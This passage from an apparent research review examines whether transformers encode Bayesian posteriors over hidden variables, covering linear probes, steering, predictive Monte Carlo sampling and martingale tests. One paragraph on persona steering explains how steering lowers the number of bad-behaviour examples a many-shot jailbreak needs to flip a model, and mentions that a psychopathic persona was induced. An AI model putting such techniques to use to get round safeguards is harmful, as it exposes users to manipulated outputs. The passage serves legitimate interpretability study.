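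Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. After training, it took 11, while a posterior over all the combinations would have needed 135. The result was similar in a network with room for all 242 dimensions. The parts of the activations that encoded different processes were nearly at right angles to one another, so a change in one had little effect on the others.

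Accurate prediction explains part of this result, the low dimension near the output, even if the network has no tendency to represent the posteriors separately. When the five outputs are independent, the log probability of a token is a sum of five terms, one per process. The last layer can produce these sums from 12 dimensions, two for each process with three outputs and three for each process with four.

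In the more informative experiment, the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which made separate posteriors inaccurate. A random token carries no information about any of the five processes, and the observer cannot tell which tokens are random, so the correct posteriors become correlated. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. With 20% noise, they stayed close to the compressed form. A network may encode a simplified posterior that leaves out the correlations between variables, even where the exact one would predict better.

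Ray and colleagues describe a process with six hidden states that combines a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout a text with one that changes. Each sequence comes from one of two versions of Mess3, so an observer has to infer both the version and its current state. The posterior probability of a state is the probability of its version multiplied by the probability of the state given that version. As evidence for one version accumulates, the triangle that represents its states grows and the other triangle shrinks towards a point.

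A linear probe recovered these posteriors from a trained transformer with an R² of about 0.985 on held-out texts. Since the next-token distribution does not determine these posteriors, the network encoded much more than its next-token prediction. The R² was about 0.45 for an untrained network, whose activations still depend on the tokens, so a moderately good fit may not result from learning. Ray and colleagues note that the geometry appears most clearly when the initial weights are small.

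Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other kinds of data. When they trained transformers on independent draws from an unknown distribution, probes could recover the sufficient statistics of the draws. When the data came from a hidden Markov process or from one of a fixed list of hypotheses, probes could recover the posterior over the hidden states or the hypotheses.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

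Nobody can calculate the correct posterior over all the hidden variables of English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added one artificial variable to otherwise ordinary text. Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered it by adding one of eight vectors to its activations at each token. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

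The hidden variable was the choice of vector. It stayed the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone. An ideal observer who knows the ring and how each vector changes Gemma's probabilities can calculate the exact posterior over the current vector. This observer's best guess was right for 76.2% of tokens. A linear probe on the new transformer was right for 57.7%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The probe's R² against the exact posterior was 0.49.

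As a control, Jerpelea trained another transformer on documents in which the variable could jump from any vector to any other. This network could not have learned about the ring, but a probe on it still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the original documents. Most of the first result therefore comes from recognising which vector is currently influencing the text, which does not require knowing how the variable moves. The remaining difference of 0.08 seems to come from knowledge of the ring, because it disappeared in the part of each document before the variable first changed, where that knowledge does not help.

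Jerpelea also asked whether the network arranged the eight values themselves in a ring. The average activations for the eight values formed one, but this could have been an artefact. Activations may retain traces of the previous value, which was always a neighbour, and this alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring was no longer the most prominent pattern. A circle with the values in the right order still explained 38% of the variation among the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 orders. For both control networks, the right order explained no more of the variation than a typical order.

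### Pretrained models reading numbers and stories

Even without control over a pretrained model's training data, researchers can choose a prompt for which the right inference is known. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the curve. When the centre of the bell curve varied, the activations lay along a curved line. Probes could distinguish nine centres between 300 and 700 with an accuracy of 87% in the first layer and 99% in the last. A probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring centres worked less well on pairs further along the line, so no single direction in the activations represented a higher centre everywhere along it.

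They also moved the centre from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The centre of the model's forecast followed quickly. The forecast widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its normal width, as one might expect of an observer unsure what has changed.

It is less clear whether the activations encode a full posterior. If the numbers have a standard deviation of 100, a sample of 100 numbers determines the centre to within about 10, which leaves little uncertainty for a probe to detect. The probes may mostly detect the model's estimate of the centre. The model's forecast also assigns a probability to every number from 0 to 999, so the centre and width have to be present near the output even if the activations do not encode a posterior.

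Stories are more like ordinary text, but they have no exact posterior to compare with. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B's own ratings instead. After each sentence of a short story, they asked the model how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then ran the model on the story without the questions and fitted linear probes to predict the ratings from its activations. On new stories, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings changed with the plot. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again after a rescue.

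The probes show that the model's activations contain the information behind its ratings before anyone asks for them. But a rating of 7 out of 10 for sadness describes how sad the story is, and need not be a probability. The probes would also predict the ratings even if they were poor judgements. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model keeps a running assessment of the story, but cannot show that the model updates this assessment by Bayes' rule.

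### Triangles in Gemma and the problem of tiling

Another approach looks for the geometry of a posterior without choosing the hidden variable in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity fills a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions). The method had first recovered all five processes in a small transformer trained on data like that of the factored-representations study, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma, it found 13 candidate groups. Automatic descriptions suggested that these groups tracked properties such as grammatical person and formality.

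However, activations can form a simplex even when they do not encode a posterior. Suppose one feature responds to first-person text, another to second-person text and a third to third-person text. Their activations may together fill a triangle, even though each feature only covers its own kind of text and the positions between the corners do not represent degrees of uncertainty. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact.

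If positions in the triangle represent a mixture, the full position should predict the next token better than any single feature. Levinson tested this on the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most. Five of the 13 candidates passed, and two of those passed both near the corners and in the interior. For comparison, Levinson also assembled random groups of features. Three of these groups met the same geometric criteria, but none of the three passed the test.

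This test rules out a single feature accounting for the result, but a group of features that respond to several different things could still pass if they are more informative together than separately. Levinson raises this possibility for the candidate with the clearest result, a group of 26 features whose corners had no consistent interpretation.

The steering results were inconclusive. Levinson pushed the model's activations towards particular corners, and another language model judged whether the resulting text fitted the description of the target corner. The group for grammatical person had the highest score, 0.42, and was the only one that both passed the prediction test and responded to steering. But one of the random groups scored 0.36, higher than most of the real candidates. It is hard to establish that any of these shapes is a posterior without labelled data that give the true value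 of the hidden variable.

### From decodable to used

Steering can test whether a network uses the information that a probe recovers, but the probe's direction is not always the best one for changing that information. In the story experiments, steering a single layer along a probe's direction had little effect because later layers corrected the change, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. Steering with the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the emotion worked in a single layer.

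Steering the model towards rating a story as sadder also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two emotions were in the model's pattern of ratings, the more steering towards one tended to raise the rating for the other, with a correlation of 0.65.

Sarfati and colleagues could measure side effects more precisely, since they knew what the forecast should look like. They took activations for a forecast centred on 300 and tried to move the centre to 500 without changing the width. When they steered in a straight line towards the activations for 700, the centre reached 500 but the forecast became much too wide. When they followed the curved line of activations instead, the width stayed close to 100. Steering in a straight line can therefore change an unintended belief along with the intended one. A similar method based on the probes also preserved the width,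 but only for centres between about 300 and 500.

A more ambitious account relates steering to the parts of Bayes' rule. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples in the prompt supply evidence about a latent concept c, while steering changes the concept's prior. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

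log (P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)) = log (P(c) / P(c′)) + log (P(x | c) / P(x | c′))

where x is the prompt and c′ stands for the absence of c. On their account, steering with strength m shifts the first term on the right in proportion to m, and N examples raise the second in proportion to a power of N. The log odds then have the form

b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

where b is the log prior odds without steering and the other constants are fitted to the data.

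The main experiments used five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a given statement, each with the answer that fitted the persona. The researchers measured how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to give the persona's answer to a new question. That answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so steering could not succeed just by making "yes" more likely. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

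It also predicts when behaviour will change suddenly. Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the persona's answer becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6, which offsets b. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that adds 4 reduces it to 4. A prompt that is harmless without steering could therefore have a large effect on a slightly steered model. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour to make the model imitate them.

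The close fit is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale. It is weaker evidence for Bayes' rule, because a model that added up influences and answered according to the total would produce the same curves. Under Bayes' rule, independent examples should also raise the log odds in proportion to their number, N, but the researchers observed slower growth, which requires the extra constant α. Calling the effect of steering a change of prior means only that the shift does not depend on the prompt, and does not imply that the network stores a prior.

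The account fits the theorem of Liu and colleagues, in which activations are linear in log posteriors, so adding a fixed vector adds a fixed amount to the log odds. But the Mess3 probes were linear in the probabilities themselves, and no activations can be exactly linear in both over a wide range. For example, when the secretly chosen coin lands heads twice, each head adds the same amount to the log odds of coin A, but the first raises its probability by 0.4 and the second by less than 0.09.

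### A test of use, and of cases absent from training

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran a stricter causal test on tiny networks with about 4,000 parameters. Their data consisted of groups of three tokens in random order. One token showed the value of a cause, plus or minus with equal probability, and the other two showed the values of its effects. Each effect matched the cause with probability p, which was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on which of three sets the tokens came from. The p = 0.9 case is equivalent to the earlier example of the secretly chosen coin, with the coin as the cause and two tosses as its effects.

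After the network has seen one effect, its belief about the cause should determine its predictions for both the cause and the other effect. The second prediction is the posterior predictive, as with the coins. The researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to encode this belief and added different amounts of it. Both predictions changed, and the relation between them stayed close to the one Bayes' rule prescribes, most closely when p was 0.9. This is much better evidence that the network uses the belief than a change in a single answer, which many unrelated interventions could produce.

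The same study shows a limit of predicting a network's behavior from an ideal observer's. For one of the three sets of tokens, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. Bayes' rule gives the right answer in those cases, but any other answer would have led to the same training loss, so the argument from low loss does not predict what the network will do there.

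The networks generalised partially. Their errors in the untrained cases were about ten times the overall average but far below those of a random baseline. They generalised because they represented tokens with the same role in similar ways across the three sets. Attention averaged the vectors of the two effects, and this average indicated only whether the evidence favoured plus, favoured minus or was balanced. A later step rescaled the activations, which strengthened the prediction when the two effects agreed. By Bayes' rule, the second effect should then double the log odds, but in the untrained cases the rescaling was too weak and they did not quite double.

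## Recovering a model's implicit prior and posterior by sampling continuations

For exchangeable sequences, predictive Monte Carlo samples from a model's own prior and posterior by having the model write long continuations. The latent variable of such a sequence is a long-run frequency, so a long enough continuation gives a value for it. Unlike fitting a linear probe to the correct posterior, this method doesn't require researchers to know that posterior or have access to the model's activations.

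### Predictive Monte Carlo

The method has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt, or nothing at all, and let it write a long rollout, sampling each token from its own next-token probabilities.
2. Compute the latent variable from the finished sequence, including the prompt. For coin tosses, this is the share of heads. For pairs of inputs and outputs, it is the set of coefficients that best fits the pairs. For a Markov chain, it is a table of how often each token follows each other token.
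3. Repeat many times from the same prompt and collect the values.

The hidden variable's values obtained from continuations of an empty prompt are samples from the model's implicit prior, and those obtained from continuations of a given prompt are samples from its implicit posterior.

Suppose a model predicts tosses of the secretly chosen coin perfectly, and the prompt is a single head. The model's probability for another head is 0.82. In a long rollout, however, the share of heads settles near 0.9 in nine rollouts out of ten and near 0.1 in the rest, because each sampled toss enters the context and moves later predictions towards one coin or the other. Over many rollouts, the values at which the share settles show the possible coins, and the frequency of each value shows that coin's posterior probability.

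By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable distribution over sequences of heads and tails is a mixture of coin-flip processes with different biases, and the long-run share of heads in a sequence is the bias of the coin that produced it. Sampling token by token draws continuations from the model's distribution given the prompt. The long-run share of heads in a sampled continuation therefore follows the posterior distribution of the coin's bias given the prompt. The Diaconis–Freedman theorem justifies the same procedure for Markov chains.

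### A uniform prior and 32 tosses

Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer trained on coin tosses. Each training sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of heads, θ, was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They then gave the transformer a prompt of 32 tosses with 5 heads and 27 tails.

With a uniform prior, the posterior density is proportional to the likelihood, θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷, so the posterior is Beta(6, 28). Its mean is 6/34, or about 0.18, slightly closer to one half than the observed share of 5/32, or about 0.16. Its standard deviation is 0.064.

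In plots of 1,000 rollouts of 450 tosses each, the shares of heads closely follow the Beta(6, 28) curve, and the shares from an empty prompt closely follow the uniform prior.

The match with Beta(6, 28) gives evidence about how the model treats the tosses, beyond what the match with the prior shows. Any model whose rollouts settle to a long-run share of heads has a prior and a posterior over that share, and Bayes' rule relates the two because both come from the same distribution over sequences. But the posterior is Beta(6, 28) only if the model gives the 32 tosses a probability of θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷ when the long-run share is θ, as it would if it treated the tosses as independent given the coin.

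### Listed tasks and new ones

Aswadi and colleagues then applied the method to three families of tasks:

| Task family | Latent variable | Estimate from a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing from an urn with 12 kinds of ball | The share of each kind | Observed shares |
| Linear regression with 8 inputs | 8 coefficients | Least-squares fit |
| Markov chain with 10 tokens | A 10 × 10 table of probabilities | Observed transitions, slightly smoothed |

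In the regression family, the network predicts only the output, so a program supplies each new set of inputs.

For each network, the researchers drew a list of tasks from a broad prior and trained the network on fresh sequences from those tasks. Task diversity is the length of the list. They compared the samples with two exact posteriors, a memorising one restricted to the listed tasks and a generalising one that includes every task possible under the broad prior.

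The method recovered what the networks had learned when the task lists were short (eight tasks for urns and regression, four for Markov chains). Samples from an empty prompt matched the list, and samples after a prompt from a listed task matched the memorising posterior. The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues suggest this is partly because a table with 90 free numbers is harder to recover and harder for a network of about 100,000 parameters to track.

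With longer lists, the posterior moved from memorising to generalising, which is the shift away from the training optimum mentioned earlier. Raventós and colleagues discovered this shift, called the task-diversity threshold, in 2023 by comparing predictions in linear regression. Aswadi and colleagues found it in the recovered posteriors of all three families.

They also reproduced transient generalisation, which Carroll and colleagues had reported in 2025. At intermediate task diversity, a network first approaches the generalising posterior and then, with more training, moves towards the memorising one. This happened with lists of 32 tasks for urns and for regression, and with lists of 8 for Markov chains. A network's implicit prior can therefore change during training even though its training distribution stays the same.

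For urns, the recovered posteriors showed the task-diversity threshold, but a comparison of next-token predictions on the same prompts did not. The researchers attribute this to the prompts containing only 16 balls, since the networks' predictions are closer to the memorising ones early in a sequence. But the rollouts continued to 255 balls, so the recovered posterior also depends on how the network predicts later in the sequence. If a network's predictions fit the listed tasks better early on and the broad prior better later, no single prior describes them all, and rollouts may mostly reveal the later one.

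The method gave an unclear result for regression prompts from tasks that were not on the list. With eight listed tasks and a prompt of eight pairs, the samples matched neither posterior. The network may actually depart from both on unfamiliar prompts, or its sequence law may not be close enough to exchangeable, in which case the samples are not draws from a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues do not know which is right. A match with a known posterior would have shown that the method worked, but without one, only a separate test of the method's assumptions could distinguish the two explanations.

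### Martingale posteriors

Statisticians developed this kind of sampling to do Bayesian inference without writing down a prior. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the idea that uncertainty about a quantity comes from missing observations. For example, someone who had seen every toss of a coin would know its bias exactly. A statistician who can predict the next observation can therefore fill in the missing ones by sampling, compute the quantity of interest, and repeat the process. The paper calls the distribution of the computed values the martingale posterior. If the predictions come from an ordinary prior and likelihood, a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that this distribution is the ordinary posterior.

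The predictions can also come from a rule with no stated prior. One simple rule draws each new toss at random from all the tosses so far and then adds it to them. If the sequence starts with 5 heads and 27 tails, the long-run share of heads follows a Beta(5, 27) distribution, with a mean of 0.156.

Sampling continuations doesn't work for some prediction rules, because the share of heads in their rollouts never settles. The martingale property is enough to prevent this. It means that sampling one more observation from the model leaves the forecast unchanged on average. After one head from the secretly chosen coin, the forecast for heads is 0.82. The next toss raises it to 0.89 with probability 0.82 or lowers it to 0.5 with probability 0.18, which averages to 0.82. The property also ensures that the share of heads, averaged over all rollouts, equals the current forecast, so sampling introduces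 no bias.

A trained network is unlikely to have the martingale property exactly, so statisticians have looked for weaker conditions on the drift, which is the average change in the forecast when the model samples one more observation. Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*, use a quasi-martingale condition, under which the sizes of the drifts must have a finite sum. In a later version of the paper, they require only that the drifts themselves have a convergent sum, so upward and downward drifts can cancel. Drifts of +1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4 and so on, times some small constant, meet the later condition but not the earlier one.

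Under some technical assumptions, either condition ensures that the forecasts converge. The samples then describe the model's eventual forecasts, whose average over rollouts can differ from the current forecast by the total expected drift.

### Checks on TabPFN

The most thorough attempts to check these conditions on a widely used network concern TabPFN, the Bayes-filtered transformer for small tables of data. Measuring the drift in one context requires sampling many possible next observations, running the network on each and averaging the changes in its forecast. With n observations in the context, a new one typically moves the forecast by roughly 1/n. If the drift is about 1/n², distinguishing it from zero takes around n² samples, or a million for a table of 1,000 rows.

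Fortini and colleagues tested the quasi-martingale condition on TabPFN, but the result was inconclusive because sampling noise hid any drift. They did not test the weaker condition on TabPFN because the same problem would arise. Instead, they tested it on small transformers trained on coin tosses, where no sampling is necessary because a toss has only two outcomes. A network trained for 50,000 steps and one trained for 600 steps were both consistent with the weaker condition, though the latter showed some visible bias. Both failed a stricter condition on the sizes of the drifts. These results are encouraging for well-trained networks on simple data, but the question about TabPFN remains open.

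*Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) uses TabPFN only for the first forecast, then updates it with a formula that has the martingale property exactly. The result is a valid martingale posterior, but its spread comes mostly from the formula, so it gives little information about how TabPFN itself would update.

In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) used TabPFN for the whole rollout, although their plots suggest that TabPFN departs slightly from the martingale property and from a relaxed version of it. They computed regression coefficients from the rollouts and constructed regions containing 95% of the sampled values. Across 100 repeated datasets, these regions contained the true coefficients 90% to 100% of the time in 16 linear regression problems and 78% to 100% of the time in 14 classification problems.

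The researchers conclude that the known conditions are stricter than necessary. Their results are good evidence that the samples are useful for statistics, but weaker evidence that the samples come from TabPFN's implicit posterior, because the test compares the regions with the truth about the data. A model with a poor prior could fail this test even if the method recovered its posterior perfectly.

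### How long a rollout has to be

Each sampled value requires a complete rollout, so the 1,000 rollouts of 450 tosses in the coin example took 450,000 predictions. Each prediction also takes more computation as the rollout gets longer. Nagler and Rügamer point out that the computation needed to run a transformer on a whole dataset grows at least with the square of the dataset's size. If the network has to reprocess the dataset at every step, doubling the length of a long rollout therefore multiplies its total computation by at least eight. With TabPFN, Ng and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per sampled value for classification and 200 seconds for regression. The rollouts are independent, so they can run in parallel.

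Stopping a rollout early introduces an error. In the Beta(6, 28) example, the prompt's 32 tosses are the same in every rollout and pull the results towards the same value. For an ideal predictor, the spread would be about 3% too narrow with rollouts of 450 tosses and 21% too narrow with rollouts of 50.

The error can be much larger for predictors that learn slowly from new data. Nagler and Rügamer calculate that, with their own update formula, sampling 1,000 observations after a dataset of 200 with 10 features would make the intervals almost 40% too narrow. They correct for this by enlarging the updates.

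Ng and colleagues check whether the rollouts converge by measuring how far the coefficients move, on average, from their values in the original data as the rollout gets longer. This distance should level off above zero. It levelled off within 500 steps in most of their 30 problems and within 1,000 in the slower ones. If it keeps changing, either the rollouts are too short or they don't converge.

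The length of the training sequences can also limit the length of a rollout. The regression networks of Aswadi and colleagues were trained on sequences of 64 pairs, and the rollouts from eight-pair prompts stopped at 64. A longer rollout would have required predictions at positions beyond those used in training.

### What carries over to language models

Aswadi and colleagues tested predictive Monte Carlo only on small networks trained on artificial data. They write that it is unknown whether the method transfers directly to large language models.

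One difficulty is that a language model's distribution over sequences is not exchangeable. Ng and colleagues chose TabPFN over language models partly because TabPFN's predictions, unlike a language model's, don't depend on the order of the rows in a table. They add that language models are trained to predict text, rather than to approximate a posterior predictive for tables.

The other difficulty is that nobody has a list of the latent variables or a formula for computing them from a finished text. Someone could still choose a feature, such as British or American spelling, sample many continuations of a story, and count how many use British spelling. That fraction estimates the model's probability that a continuation will use British spelling, without requiring a theorem about exchangeability. But it doesn't show that the writer's variety of English is a latent variable that explains other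 word choices, which would require the independence test described earlier. Short continuations are also hard to classify because they may not contain any word whose spelling differs between the two.

For numerical predictions, a researcher can impose a latent variable. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes prompting a language model with a type of formula, such as a linear one, and asking it to predict the outcome for various inputs. Fitting the formula to the answers gives values for its parameters, which one can use to estimate an implicit prior and posterior over them. One can then check whether the model's predictions reflect the prior it gives when prompted for one. If the formula fits badly, the model is probably not using a formula of that type.

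Aswadi and colleagues also suggest studying language models indirectly, by training a small transformer on text from a known mixture of personas, exposing it to examples of bad behaviour, and using rollouts to track how its posterior over the personas changes.

### Iterated in-context learning

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses another way to sample from a prior, adapted from a method that psychologists use with people. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and they asked again using that age. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds for each question.

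The method assumes that the model answers by sampling from its posterior. Suppose the latest hypothesis h is a draw from the prior. The program generates data d from p(d | h), and the model draws a new hypothesis h′ from its posterior given d. The pairs (h, d) and (h′, d) have the same joint distribution, so h′ is also a draw from the prior. Under mild conditions, the distribution of hypotheses in the chain approaches the prior from any starting point.

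In the example of the secretly chosen coin, the chain quickly approaches the prior of 0.5. In each round, the program tosses the current coin once and the model names a coin by sampling from its posterior. If the chain starts at coin A, the model names A with probability 0.82 after one round, 0.70 after two and 0.502 after twelve. Unlike predictive Monte Carlo, this method doesn't need long rollouts or an exchangeable sequence law, but the researcher has to choose the hypotheses and the likelihood.

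Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's results with human priors visually and found that they mostly resembled each other for lifespans, baking times, the strength of causes and other quantities. GPT-4 estimated the lengths of pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people, who tend to overestimate them. Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to future events and obtained a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI.

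The recovered priors for causal strength were checked by using them to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. For causes that produce an effect, the recovered prior did slightly better than a uniform one, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85. For causes that prevent an effect, its correlation was 0.79 against 0.72, but its typical error was slightly larger. These results only modestly support the claim that the method found the prior GPT-4 uses.

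For coins, GPT-4 received the outcomes of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in another hundred, and a program used this prediction to generate the next ten tosses. Repeating these steps produced chains that, strangely, ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4's prior were that nearly every coin is completely biased. Human chains show the same pattern.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a model with no such expectation could produce this pattern. Suppose the model always repeats the observed share, so that after seeing 3 heads in 10 it predicts 30 in 100. The number of heads then changes at random from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. A chain that starts with 3 heads ends at 10 with probability 0.3 and at 0 with probability 0.7. Cui and Yu call the final distribution a "false prior" because it reflects the starting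 point and the procedure.

One proposed test is to start the chains from different values and check whether the final distributions agree. It was applied to six models, not including the original GPT-4. On the coin task, GPT-4o mini failed, and its results fitted a rule of repeating the observed share of heads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same distribution from every start, but for both Claude models it was centred on 50%. GPT-4o's chains always ended near 100% heads, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and so the chains could not get stuck there. All six models passed on the lifespan task.

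A model can pass the test even if the results are not its prior. Suppose a model predicted 78 for every man under 78, and a few years beyond his current age for any older man. It would end up near 78 from any starting point. Its answers would show its best guess about lifespans, but not how widely it expects them to vary. Chatbots could plausibly behave this way, because training on rewards favours giving the best answer over sampling from a posterior.

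## Whether a model's predictions are coherent enough to express one posterior

Rollouts give samples from a posterior only if a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. Next-token probabilities define a single distribution over texts, so a model's predictions within one text always obey the rules of probability. A posterior over a hidden variable often requires more. For a coin of unknown bias, the forecast should not drift on average as the model samples more tosses, and the order of the tosses should not matter. A model should also give consistent answers when we ask about the same fact in two ways. The chain rule guarantees none of these three properties, and researchers have found violations of each.

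### What the chain rule leaves open

A model has the martingale property if, for every item z and every k ≥ 1,

P(xₙ₊ₖ = z | x₁ … xₙ) = P(xₙ₊₁ = z | x₁ … xₙ)

The forecast for any later item is then the same as the forecast for the next one. The law of total probability gives an equation that looks similar:

P(xₙ₊₂ = z | x₁ … xₙ) = Σ P(xₙ₊₁ = y | x₁ … xₙ) × P(xₙ₊₂ = z | x₁ … xₙ, y), summed over every item y

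Every probability distribution over sequences satisfies this equation. We can use it to calculate the forecast for the item after next, but that forecast can differ from the one for the next item. For example, after a head, a model that always writes HTHTHT… gives heads a probability of 0 for the next item and 1 for the item after that.

A less extreme case is a model that overreacts to tosses of the secretly chosen coin. After one head, it correctly gives another head a probability of 0.82. If the second toss is also a head, it gives a third head 0.95 instead of the correct 0.89, and if the second toss is a tail, it gives the correct 0.5. After the first head, its probability of heads on the third toss is therefore 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.87. The model has a valid distribution over sequences, but when it samples from itself, its probability of heads rises on average from 0.82 to 0.87,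 which can't happen with any mixture of coins.

Every exchangeable law has the martingale property, so a model without it is not exchangeable. The property does not guarantee exchangeability, although Fortini and colleagues note that it makes the items approximately exchangeable far enough into the sequence.

A model's probabilities of answering "yes" to "Will it rain tomorrow?" and to "Will tomorrow be dry?" are conditional on different texts. No rule of probability connects the two numbers, because the model's distribution over texts assigns probabilities to the word "yes" and not to rain. They have to add up to 1 only if both express the same posterior about the weather.

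### Tossing coins with GPT-3 and GPT-4

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the first direct test of the martingale property in language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and lets a language model generate the rest. If the generated results change the model's forecast on average, the model is adding apparent evidence without new data.

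They used coin tosses with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, 0 or 1. They also used sentences about patients, in which 70% of those with a certain symptom and 30% of those without it had a disease. The models were Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the tests, GPT-4.

Each model continued the data, and the researchers calculated three statistics from its rollouts:

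- The difference between the average sampled value early and late in the rollout, which should be zero.
- The difference between an item's correlation with the item right after it and its correlation with later ones, which should also be zero. For the secretly chosen coin, a head makes the next toss and the tenth toss equally more likely to be heads.
- The spread of the latent variable's values across rollouts. With n observations in the prompt, it should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

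For comparison, they calculated the same statistics for an exact Bayesian predictor. When the prompt contained 50 coin tosses and the rollouts were 25 tosses long, most models stayed within the range expected of that predictor, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Models left the range more often when the rollouts were 100 tosses long. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers centred on −1, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictor in other settings. Both models tested on the patient sentences failed. The spread shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to that rate.

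Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but they acknowledge that a pretrained model can at best approximate Bayesian learning and that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, 63% of its rollouts of 100 tosses contain at least one error. Failures on short rollouts are therefore stronger evidence against Bayesian learning than failures on long ones. GPT-3 did better than GPT-4 in the coin tests, and the researchers suggest that further training to follow instructions may explain this.

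### An ideal Bayesian that fails the test

One reply is that ordinary text is not exchangeable, so a good model's predictions of it should not be either. Someone may have made up the list of coin tosses on a web page, and people who do this tend to switch between heads and tails too often.

Suppose a list of tosses is equally likely to come from a fair coin or from a person who switches between heads and tails 70% of the time. The first toss is heads. The probability that the second is also heads is 0.5 for the coin and 0.3 for the person, so the posterior predictive probability is 0.4. For the third toss, before the second is seen, the probabilities of heads are 0.5 and 0.58, which average to 0.54. The forecast differs between the two tosses even though the predictor applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

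The probability of each source does have the martingale property. The fair coin has a posterior of 0.5 after the first head. A second head raises this to 0.625 with probability 0.4, and a tail lowers it to 0.417 with probability 0.6, which averages to 0.5. The same is true of any hidden variable that stays fixed throughout a text, because the law of total probability applies to it directly:

Σ P(y | text so far) × P(h | text so far, y) = P(h | text so far), summed over every next item y

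So the martingale property of next-item forecasts tests one type of latent explanation, in which the items are independent given the hidden variable. Falck and colleagues' results count against that type. They are compatible with a posterior over sources that include invented lists, but they don't support it, because the statistics show drift in the forecasts without showing whether it matches what such a mixture would produce. Adding another possible source after each failure would produce an account that fits any result.

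### Asking the same question repeatedly

*From Drift to Coherence* runs the test in a setting closer to everyday use. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, one letter per line. Because there were few possible answers, they could read each forecast directly from the model's probabilities instead of estimating it from samples.

For Llama on a commonsense question, the average forecast drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The researchers reduced the drift in two ways. They started the list with "seed" answers, which the model had given when asked the question in the ordinary way, and they fine-tuned the model so that its forecast for the next answer matched its forecast for answers up to six places ahead. Combining the two methods worked best.

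The paper compares the early drift to a warm-up phase, after which the model reaches its true belief. Llama's accuracy makes this doubtful:

| How Llama-3.1-8B answered | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the ordinary way | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeatedly, without seed answers | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Repeatedly, after five seed answers | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |

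Without seeds, the repeated answers settled on a distribution that was right much less often than the model's ordinary answer. The seeds probably restored accuracy because they put the ordinary answers into the context.

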